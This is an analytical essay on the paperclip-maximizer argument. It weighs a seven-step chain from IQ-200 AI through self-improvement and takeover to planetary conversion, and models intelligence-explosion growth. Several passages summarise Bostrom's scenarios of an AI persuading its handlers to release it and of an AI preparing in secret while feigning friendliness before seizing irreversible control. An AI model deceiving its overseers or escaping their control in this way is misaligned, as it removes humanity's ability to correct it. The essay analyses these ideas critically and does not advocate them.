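# Could an AI at IQ 200 Quickly Turn the Solar System into Paperclips?

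## The claim and the steps it depends on

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to think about what a very capable machine might do if its goal had nothing to do with human welfare. One strong claim is that once such an AI reaches IQ-200 performance, its intelligence alone will enable it to make itself smarter, invent new technology, take control from humans, and turn the solar system into paperclips within a few decades. IQ-200 performance here means intellectual performance beyond nearly any human's. The number is only a loose description, because psychologists built the IQ scale to compare people.

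Nobody seems to have made the claim in exactly those words. It combines ideas from quite different periods, some hedged much more carefully than others.

The oldest part of the claim is the idea that thinking machines will soon out-think people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965, the British mathematician Irving John Good described how this could happen. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than people could, and the better machine could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means rapid growth in AI ability caused by AIs building better AIs.

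History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the passage only as far as Good's famous line that such a machine is the last invention people need ever make. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes the condition that follows, that the machine has to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, which is a reason to be careful with dates in this field, though the mechanism doesn't depend on the date.

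Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. This report uses the term for an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom guessed that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would be much easier than reaching human-level AI, and might take "days rather than years". People now call this move from about human ability to far beyond it takeoff. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would then probably develop molecular manufacturing, the building of things atom by atom, and with it very powerful computers, weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, and space probes that copy themselves. Quite possibly nobody could stop it. If its programmers had made a mistake in specifying its goal, it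 might start turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

Bostrom's 2003 paper already contains most of the claim, but it gives no IQ figure and no timetable for converting anything. Its "days" refer only to takeoff, and its "few decades" is how soon some other authors thought superintelligence might arrive. A reader who combines these gets a much stronger claim than the one Bostrom made.

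Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* worked the story out at length, and its main thesis is again more modest than the composite. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, gives the thesis as a conditional claim that if there is an explosion of machine intelligence, human extinction is a plausible default outcome. One of the supporting claims is that the AI could bring any resources on Earth under its control, but this claim doesn't cover other planets.

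### Why paperclips

Bostrom could have picked almost any goal. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that he chose paperclips because nobody is likely to build an AI with this goal, and because paperclips carry little apparent danger or emotional weight, whereas curing cancer or winning wars would stir the reader's feelings. The goal is harmless in small amounts, and a factory that makes a million paperclips a day is an ordinary factory. All of the trouble comes from "as many as possible", because no number of paperclips would complete the job.

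Capping the number of paperclips may not limit how much material the AI uses. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of part of the 2014 book, describes an AI that wants exactly ten paperclips. After making and counting ten, it is very sure of the total but could be slightly surer, so it builds a better sensor, and then a second sensor to check the first. Since nothing else has any value to it, even a tiny gain in certainty is worth any amount of material. This argument applies only to an agent that doesn't care how much it uses up and never settles for "good enough". Whether anyone would build such an agent, deliberately or by accident, is a separate question.

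### The chain

Seven things have to go right for the maximizer (and wrong for everybody else).

1. An AI reaches IQ-200 performance. The next step then has a researcher at least as good as the people who built it.
2. It improves beyond that level, by designing better AIs or better versions of itself. If this goes far enough the result is a superintelligence. How fast it goes depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before.
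3. It works out new technology. Ideas have to become designs that function in the physical world: robots, weapons, perhaps machines that copy themselves.
4. It achieves takeover, meaning that it gains control which humans cannot reverse. Now nobody can switch it off, and the mines, power stations and factories are its own.
5. Its industry multiplies. Automated factories build more automated factories until the AI has an industrial base far larger than today's, one that can work off the Earth.
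6. It takes planets apart and makes the material into paperclips, or into things that make paperclips.
7. It wants to do all this to the end.

The last item is out of order, since the AI must have the goal from the start and keep it through every redesign. If it drops the goal halfway, it loses its reason to carry out the later steps.

The other steps don't have to happen in the order listed. People might build the self-multiplying factories for ordinary commercial reasons, years before any takeover. An AI might also win control without inventing anything. Bostrom thought that even an AI confined to an isolated computer, with only a text channel to the outside, might talk its handlers into letting it out. *Superintelligence 8*, the same reading group's summary of another chapter, outlines a scenario from the book in which the AI first improves itself with human help, then mostly on its own,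 then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and only then acts in the open. There, the AI could do a lot of step 3 before anyone knows there is a contest.

In the same chapter, Bostrom asks what abilities an actor would need to take over much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about risks to its own survival, united, and unopposed. He concludes that the bar seems to be low and that human intelligence already clears it. If he is right, a mind no cleverer than ours could in principle complete the industrial and planetary steps, given enough time. But it could not count on beating everybody else or finishing within a few decades. Superhuman intelligence is therefore needed for steps 2 to 4 and the deadline, and the claim assumes that intelligence alone is enough for them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed this assumption in a review of the book, arguing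 that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

### Three readings

People who argue about this claim are often arguing about different claims, so it helps to fix three strengths of it.

On the control reading, the AI takes irreversible control and starts expanding. On the rocky-planet reading, it goes on to convert Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. On the literal reading, it converts all the matter in the solar system, including the giant planets and the Sun. The four rocky planets together have about twice the Earth's mass, and the Sun has about 333,000 times the Earth's mass, so converting all four planets would be around six millionths of what the literal reading requires.

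Each reading includes the weaker ones, so an objection can defeat a strong reading without affecting a weaker one. If nothing can take the Sun apart in under a million years, the literal reading is false, because its deadline is a few decades. The rocky-planet reading might still hold, and the control reading is unaffected. An argument that no AI could win control from humans would defeat all three.

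The reassuring objections to the claim tend to concern the large, slow, physical steps at the end of the chain. If an AI took irreversible control in year three and then needed ten thousand years to dismantle the planets, the claim would be false by a very wide margin, but the outcome for anyone alive in year three would already be settled. *Superintelligence 12* lists "We don't get a second try" among the marks of this kind of failure, and that comes from the loss of control, however long the dismantling takes.

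Conversely, someone who has given good reasons to fear a takeover has not shown that the solar system will become paperclips by 2060.

### Combining the doubts

One way to estimate the probability of the whole claim is to give each of the seven steps a probability and multiply. *Superintelligence 12* quotes a similar remark by Steven Pinker about "the chain of probabilities that would have to multiply out" before disaster. Pinker was talking about a human villain who builds an army of robots and has to recruit accomplices, keep them loyal and avoid detection, but it is natural to try the same calculation for a runaway AI.

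Say each of the seven steps has a 50% chance. Seven coin flips all come up heads 0.8% of the time, so the claim looks close to negligible. But the multiplication is only valid if the steps are independent, in the sense that success at one tells us nothing about the next. The correct rule is

P(all seven) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

and those later factors can be a lot higher than 50%.

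Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In the first, intelligence can achieve a great deal, and each step has a 90% chance. In the second, it soon runs into limits, and each step has a 10% chance. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance, as before, but the chance of all seven is half of 0.9⁷ plus half of 0.1⁷, or 24%. That is about thirty times the coin-flip answer, because each success is evidence that we are in the first world. Once step 1 has happened, the chance of step 2 rises to 82%.

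That example goes too far, because not all of the steps share a cause. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, we can infer almost nothing from an AI's intelligence about whether it wants paperclips, and step 7 should get a separate 50%, which lowers the total to 13%. The energy needed to pull a planet apart also doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence. Success at one step can even make another less likely. For example, if an AI's factories are visibly multiplying before it has control, people have a strong reason to act.

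For the control reading, which skips steps 5 and 6, the same three calculations give 3%, 30% and 16%. None of these figures is an estimate, but they show that a set of reasonable doubts can support a figure under one percent or over twenty, depending on whether they are all forms of the same doubt. A sceptic who thinks that intelligence has steeply diminishing returns has a single strong argument against three or four steps. This is a better argument than multiplying the probabilities of many steps, but it is riskier, because if it is wrong, it fails against all of those steps at once.

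### Which steps people dispute

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) gives some idea of how the arguments are distributed. The study used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises and conclusions. The guests include many technology executives and academics. Two models did this separately, and a third compared their results and produced a final version. The first round covered 463 episodes and 408 speakers. A 2026 revision added later episodes, sorted the arguments about existential risk into types, and counted the speakers who made each type. Two doctoral students checked the output for 30 summaries and accepted 196 of its 200 chains of reasoning without reservation.

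When an optimist and a pessimist differed on existential risk, the disagreement was about forecasts or causes more often than the mix of premises in their arguments would predict, and about current facts or values less often. These are some of the types of premise. A guest can appear in more than one row, so the counts don't add up to the number of guests.

| Argument | Speakers | Bearing on the chain |
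|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with goals at odds with human welfare removes humanity | 12 | For takeover and a lasting goal |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | 10 | For self-improvement and takeover |
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | Against the first two steps |
| AI is a tool, and the danger is human misuse | 8 | Against AI having goals of its own |
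| AI has no evolved drives, so no motive to threaten anyone | 5 | Against the goal |
| Real intelligence rules out single-minded goals | 4 | Against the goal |
| Computing infrastructure takes years to build, so there is time to respond | 2 | Against a fast takeoff |
| Bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion | 1 | Against self-improvement |
| The Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI | 1 | Against the industrial and planetary steps |

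The most common objection in the table is about whether superintelligence is coming at all. One of its premises is that AI is narrow and shows no visible path to general ability, which was easier to believe in 2018, when the earliest interviews took place, than it is now. The next most common objections are about what goals an AI would have.

Physical limits hardly come up. Two speakers mention infrastructure, and one mentions the Earth's resources. This is weak evidence about how good the physical arguments are, because podcast guests are not a random sample of any group, and Fridman's guests were mostly discussing whether humanity survives, which doesn't depend on the energy needed to dismantle Jupiter.

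## What IQ-200 performance would mean for a machine

The claim is about how quickly an AI could act after reaching IQ-200 performance, so we need to define IQ 200. A person's IQ indicates their rank among other people. Psychologists give a test to a large sample, set the average result at 100, and fit the results to a bell curve on which one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 15 points. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. You can use a score to work out what share of people did worse on the same test, but someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

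An IQ of 200 is (200 − 100) / 15 = 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. On a perfect bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that high.

| IQ | People above it | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 200 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |

To calibrate a test at some level, psychologists need people at that level. A sample of 3,000 contains about four people above 145 and probably nobody above 160. Higher scores are extrapolated by assuming that scores keep following the bell curve, and small choices in the scale then matter a lot. With the usual standard deviation of 15, one person in 76 billion would score 200, and the top-ranked person alive would score about 195. Some tests use a standard deviation of 16, which makes a score of 200 one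 in 5 billion.

An older definition of IQ did produce scores of 200. Early testers divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 200. That score describes a child who is far ahead of other children the same age, and it has no obvious meaning for an adult or a machine.

For an AI, then, "IQ 200" can't be a measurement, and we can't tell from it how far beyond people the AI would be.

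### Einstein at 200

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses 200 differently, on an imagined scale that puts rats at 10, chimps at 30, a "village idiot" at 60, average people at 100 and Einstein at 200. Alexander warned in capital letters that IQ does not work this way. The scale was meant to illustrate what people assume when they expect a slow takeoff. If AI gains two points a year, it needs fifty years to get from the average person to Einstein, which leaves plenty of time to study it.

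Alexander then argued that the spacing is wrong. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimps, and about five million to get from chimps to humans. Getting from the average human to Einstein took no further evolution, only ordinary variation. Alexander redrew the scale with rats at 30, chimps at 60, the village idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. On this scale, an AI gaining the same two points a year goes from average to Einstein in one year, and five years later it is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot.

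Einstein's score halves between the two versions, though his intelligence is the same in both. The change comes entirely from the spacing, which Alexander chose. The evolutionary argument for the narrow spacing is only suggestive, because how long evolution took over a step may have little to do with how hard that step is for engineers.

In mathematics, though, AI did cross the upper part of the human range quickly. The blog post *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* estimates how rare an American student who matches an AI in competitions would be, and converts that rarity to an IQ using the bell curve. About one in 600 students qualifies for the AIME, an invitational exam for strong school students. That corresponds to an IQ of 144, a level OpenAI's o1 reached in 2024. A perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad is about one in 8 million, or 177, and two AI systems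 achieved one in July 2026 under official grading. These figures mix talent with training and opportunity, since most students never try. They also stop at 177 because the Olympiad can't measure ability beyond a perfect score.

### Giving an AI an IQ test

Tracking AI, an independent website, gives chatbots two IQ tests. The first is Mensa Norway's public *IQ Test*, which has 35 visual puzzles worth one point each and a 25-minute time limit. Tracking AI keeps the second test unpublished so that its questions are less likely to appear in models' training data.

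OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. About one person in 120 scores 136 or higher, and about one in seven scores 116 or higher. The most likely explanation for the gap is that o3's training data included puzzles like the public ones, although the unpublished test may also be harder.

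Scores have risen since. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* lists 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro on the public test. The Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished test in July 2026. They were the first models to pass 130 on that test, and Claude 5 Fable was next with exactly 130. Mensa Norway's test could never show 200, however good the models get. Everyone who solves all 35 puzzles gets the same top score, including those who could solve harder ones.

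The format of the test also matters a lot. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, describes a University of California study of 18 models, mostly from the GPT-4 generation. The best scored about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones, and every model got zero on counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern. Microsoft's Bing Chat offered three modes that ran the same model with different hidden instructions and got different scores.

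Even the formula for converting answers into an IQ can change the score. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, gives Gemini 2.5 Flash an IQ of 121 by one standard method and 81 by another. I wouldn't rely on those exact figures, because every model in the paper gets a perfect mark on one measure of general knowledge, which looks like a scoring error.

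Even if somebody fixed all of this, a score would mean less for a machine than for a person. In people, skill at these puzzles tends to go with a wider set of abilities, which is why the puzzles matter. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that this is at best a correlation within one species. It need not hold for a system with a different structure and history.

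### Past the best humans in one field

The clearest case of AI passing the best humans is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the proof and confirmed it the next day.

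A human was involved throughout. By Alpöge's account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. So the proof shows what a very good mathematician and a machine can do together, rather than what the machine can do unprompted. It is also nearly useless as an explanation. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026).

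By comparison, the best IQ score on Tracking AI's unpublished test in July was 136. About 65 million living people would match or beat that score, and none of them had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The two results come from different models four months apart, but an IQ test was a poor guide to what was about to happen in mathematics.

Mathematics also suits machines unusually well. A proof-checker can reject a bad argument immediately and with very little computation, so a system can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works. No such checker exists for running a company or winning a war.

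### Where the same systems fail

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and AI models on 17 kinds of visual task that require looking around a picture repeatedly, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, got 10.6%, with zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. These models had excellent results in reasoning and programming, but they failed some tasks that a child could do. The test dates from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

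The weaknesses go beyond vision. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems from their results on a battery of tests. Factual memory, language and social understanding ranked among the strongest, while planning, simulating actions and keeping track of out-of-sight objects ranked among the weakest. The weakness in planning matters here because taking control from humans would require a lot of it.

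Reliability also matters. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests it by repeating easy questions many times. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model answered 92.4% of the questions correctly every time. An occasional error matters little in a chat, but it could ruin a secret plan with thousands of steps.

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and this pattern is stronger in them than in people. In people, a single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in mental test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

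Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that this common factor is weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Krakauer admits that the later group has only four models, too few to establish a decline. Some of the common factor also reflects improvement over time, since newer models beat older ones at almost everything. After Krakauer removed that trend from a set of five benchmarks, the factor's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high.

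A factor like this lets you rank models against each other, but it doesn't place them on the human scale. It also depends on which tests are used. Krakauer's benchmarks cover subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, so being unable to count loops in a picture doesn't lower a model's score.

### Speed and copies

The Mensa Norway test gives no bonus for finishing early, so a machine that solves all 35 puzzles in a second gets the same score as a person who needs the full 25 minutes. In most other settings, that difference in speed would matter a lot. Alexander imagined an Einstein-level AI that makes one revolutionary discovery every five years. If it had exactly the same thoughts on a computer two hundred times faster, it would make one about every nine days.

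The score also leaves out memory. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list small working memory, slow reading and rapid forgetting among the human limits that machines largely lack. An AI is also a file, so anyone with enough computers can run many copies of it and pass whatever one copy learns in training to the rest.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Say a genius works 2,000 hours a year for forty years, which makes 80,000 hours. Now take a million copies of an AI at exactly that genius's level, each thinking ten times as fast and never stopping. (Both numbers are assumptions, and every copy needs its own computing power.) In one year they do

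1,000,000 × 10 × 8,760 hours ≈ 88 billion hours

of genius-level thinking. That is 1.1 million careers a year, or about 3,000 a day, and an IQ test would give every copy the same score as the one genius.

The total overstates what the copies can do, though, because some work can't be split up. Suppose a problem would fill the genius's whole forty-year career, and the copies can divide nine tenths of the work between them, but each step in the last tenth has to wait for the one before. The copies finish their shared part in 26 seconds. The last tenth is 8,000 hours of thinking, which takes 800 hours, or 33 days, at ten times human speed. A single fast copy working alone would need 333 days for the whole problem. So most of the improvement on forty years comes from thinking faster and never stopping. The other 999,999 copies make the work ten times faster again, and adding a second million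 would save only 13 seconds.

Copies can also all get stuck on the same problem. In the study that Petrova describes, a small model improved when a much stronger one criticised its answers, but the largest models gained almost nothing from criticising their own. If a problem needs an idea that no mind at that level would have, a million such minds may all fail. If instead each attempt has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of success, a million attempts give about ten correct answers. A proof-checker would find them immediately, but without one, somebody has to pick them out of the million.

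### Whether there is a moment

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even "human-level" marks a definite point, and their argument applies equally to an IQ of 200. To give an AI one overall score, you would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each counts, and combine the results. Someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep combining superhuman and subhuman abilities, without ever resembling a person overall. They also warn sceptics that a bizarre mistake on one task doesn't prove low general ability, just as being fooled by an optical illusion doesn't prove it in a person.

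More benchmarks won't settle what an IQ of 200 would mean for a machine. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, notes that most benchmark scores have no natural units, so a steeper line on a chart need not mean faster progress. According to *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, scores can rank models without showing how much better one is than another, and tests of people have the same problem.

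I find the case against a single scale convincing, but it still leaves some thresholds. An AI that beat the best humans at every kind of task would rank above them however the tasks were weighted, and one that beat them at none would not. In between, where AI is now, whether it has passed them depends on the weights. "Reaching IQ 200" is therefore more like a period than a moment. That period has arguably begun in mathematics, but as of July it had not begun in counting tangled loops.

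The paperclip maximizer wouldn't need every ability. Self-improvement takes skill at AI research, new technology takes engineering, and takeover probably takes planning and persuasion. An AI that can't count loops could still be the best AI researcher in the world and start improving itself. Another AI might prove theorems that nobody else can prove and still lose track of any plan longer than a week. The important milestone for the next step in the chain is when AI becomes better at building AI than the people who build it, which an IQ test doesn't measure.

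## How fast an AI could improve itself beyond that level

Researchers call the loop of AI building better AI recursive self-improvement. It can happen without an AI editing its own program. At an AI company, researchers think of changes to the way they train models, such as a more efficient algorithm or cleaner data. They test the changes on small models, which takes computing power, and discard most of them. The rest go into a large training run, which can last for months and produces the next model. Once AI does part of this work, a better model does that part better or faster, which helps the next round. If the gains keep growing from round to round, the result is Good's intelligence explosion.

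An AI at that level might not improve itself quickly. One reason, given in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), is that saving effort at one stage of development doesn't necessarily shorten the whole cycle. If AI writes all the code in an afternoon but the training run still takes three months, the next model arrives in about three months.

### The growth equation

Most recent models of the loop start from one equation:

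dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of AI ability, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the initial speed of progress. The exponent r sets how strongly ability feeds back into further progress, and in the long run it matters far more than k.

If r is 1, doubling the AI's ability doubles the speed at which it improves, so ability grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line (a vertical asymptote) at a definite date.

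Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so the effect of small differences in r compounds with each doubling. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Date of the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | none |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | none |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | none |
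| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 2 years | 2 years |

Hardly anyone expects AI ability to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that an asymptote, a date at which the equation predicts infinite ability, is a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before then. The equation could still describe the years leading up to that date well.

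The paperclip claim also doesn't require r to be above 1. If r is 0.8, each doubling of ability takes longer than the last, but ability still rises a thousandfold in 20 years, which is within "a few decades".

### Where r comes from

The usual derivation borrows a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive it is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for twice as many researchers getting less than twice as much done because some of them try the same things at the same time. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out.

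With a fixed number of human researchers, L is constant, so r is just 1 − β. That is below 1, and progress can't even stay exponential. The situation changes when AI does the research. Let A be the efficiency of the AI, meaning how many AI researchers of a fixed standard a given set of chips can run. If C is the amount of computing power, then L = C × A, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

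dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is bigger than β. This happens when the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, doubling the number of AI researchers gets 52% more research done, while the next percentage gain in efficiency becomes 32% harder. Research output grows faster than the difficulty, and r is 1.2. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.8. In the table above, a thousandfold gain takes six years when r is 1.2 and twenty years when r is 0.8.

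80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* states the same condition in terms of whether doubling the research effort going into AI algorithms, with the number of chips constant, would at least double the algorithms' quality. Estimates from past research don't settle this, though the article says there is a good chance that it would.

Ord points out a gap in this derivation. The variable A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of equally intelligent researchers, none of whom becomes more intelligent. Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But equally intelligent researchers can all get stuck on the same problems, so the equation may be a poor guide to what happens beyond IQ-200 performance.

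### Why the length of a round matters

In the equation, every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one, whereas real improvement comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and he proved that a vertical asymptote is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

Suppose each round takes a year, ability starts at 2, and each round adds the square of the current ability. In the continuous equation, this would be r = 2, which has an asymptote. In yearly rounds, ability grows extremely fast, from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806, and then more than 3 million. But it is still finite after ten years, because there have been only ten rounds and each added a finite amount, however large.

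If the rounds get shorter, ability can reach infinity by a definite date, but only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date and their gains add up to infinity. For that many rounds to fit, they must shrink quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years. But if the nth round takes 1/n years (a year, then six months, then four months), the first million rounds take about 14 years, and the total keeps rising without limit.

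How much each round achieves has very little effect on whether growth reaches an asymptote. Ord compares two loops. In one, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A quickly becomes too long to write down, but it never reaches an asymptote. In the other, the nth round takes very slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches an asymptote after about a century.

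For the same reason, a falling doubling time does not mean that the curve will become vertical. If a company releases one model a year, and successive models multiply their predecessors' ability by two, then four, then sixteen, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six to three. But each generation still takes a year, so the curve never becomes vertical.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known example of shrinking rounds in 1985. Computer speeds double every two years. Then AI takes over the research that makes this happen, and the AI runs on those same computers. After the first doubling, which takes two years, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on. The total is

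2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and at the end of year four, computers are infinitely fast.

The twentieth doubling in this series would take two minutes, in which the AI would have to design, make and install a new generation of chips. A more realistic calculation would repeat the example with a minimum time for each generation.

| Shortest possible round | Computer speed after 4 years | Growth after that |
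|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | – |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4,096-fold a year |
| 3 months | 32 times | 16-fold a year |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2-fold a year |

If each doubling takes at least three months, a millionfold gain takes until late in year eight instead of just before the end of year four. Growth no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, but it is still faster than anything in the history of computing.

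Ord thinks a floor is very likely, because the loops that matter most are slow. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's finest chip patterns could take decades, and developing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months. Rewriting the software around a finished model may take seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out. Greater intelligence would only partly speed up these loops. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) models a more intelligent researcher as one who wastes fewer tests, but each test still takes as long.

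Ord thinks progress would probably start out exponential at human speed. It would accelerate as AI takes over the work and each round of improvement gets shorter, then settle into a much steeper exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally, it would level off near some ceiling. Ord adds that even a plain tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would deliver a decade of progress every year, which would be dangerous enough.

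### Whether thinking can replace computing power

AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. AI could increase the amount of thinking very quickly, but if every good idea has to be tested in a large experiment, most of the extra thinkers will be waiting for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company responds by using σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and the condition for an explosion is the same as before, λ bigger than β. When σ is below 1, they are complements. An explosion with a fixed stock of chips would then require ideas to get easier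 to find over time, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024: wages, headcounts, the rental price of chips, and the computing power used for training. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year, which they analysed in two ways.

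The baseline analysis counts raw computing power. Over the decade, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher. This gives σ = 2.58, which means thinking can replace computing power quite easily.

The alternative analysis counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is worthless without extra experiments.

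The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a researcher needs large experiments or just computing power. Even the baseline estimate is fragile, since it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power. They also had no direct figures for research computing. Instead, they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They say this could make the alternative estimate badly wrong.

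Whether σ is below 1 determines whether the growth has a limit, but it is more useful to know how high that limit is. Suppose that thinking and computing power start out equally important in Whitfill and Wu's formula, and that computing power then stays fixed while the amount of thinking rises without limit. If σ is 0, research effort doesn't increase at all, and if σ is 0.5, it doubles. If σ is 0.89, research effort levels off at about 300 times its starting level, so the explosion could still be enormous even though it has a limit.

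A better AI might also need fewer large experiments. If it could learn from a tiny model what a human researcher learns only from a huge one, the bottleneck would matter less as the AI improved. We can't tell from the data how likely this is, because the data end before AI was doing much of the research.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad made the most systematic attack on the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that this would require very fast growth for a very long time, an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he doesn't think its defenders have any. David Chalmers, for instance, assumed that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design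 intelligent systems, which is close to assuming that r is at least 1.

Thorstad then gives reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same regular pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

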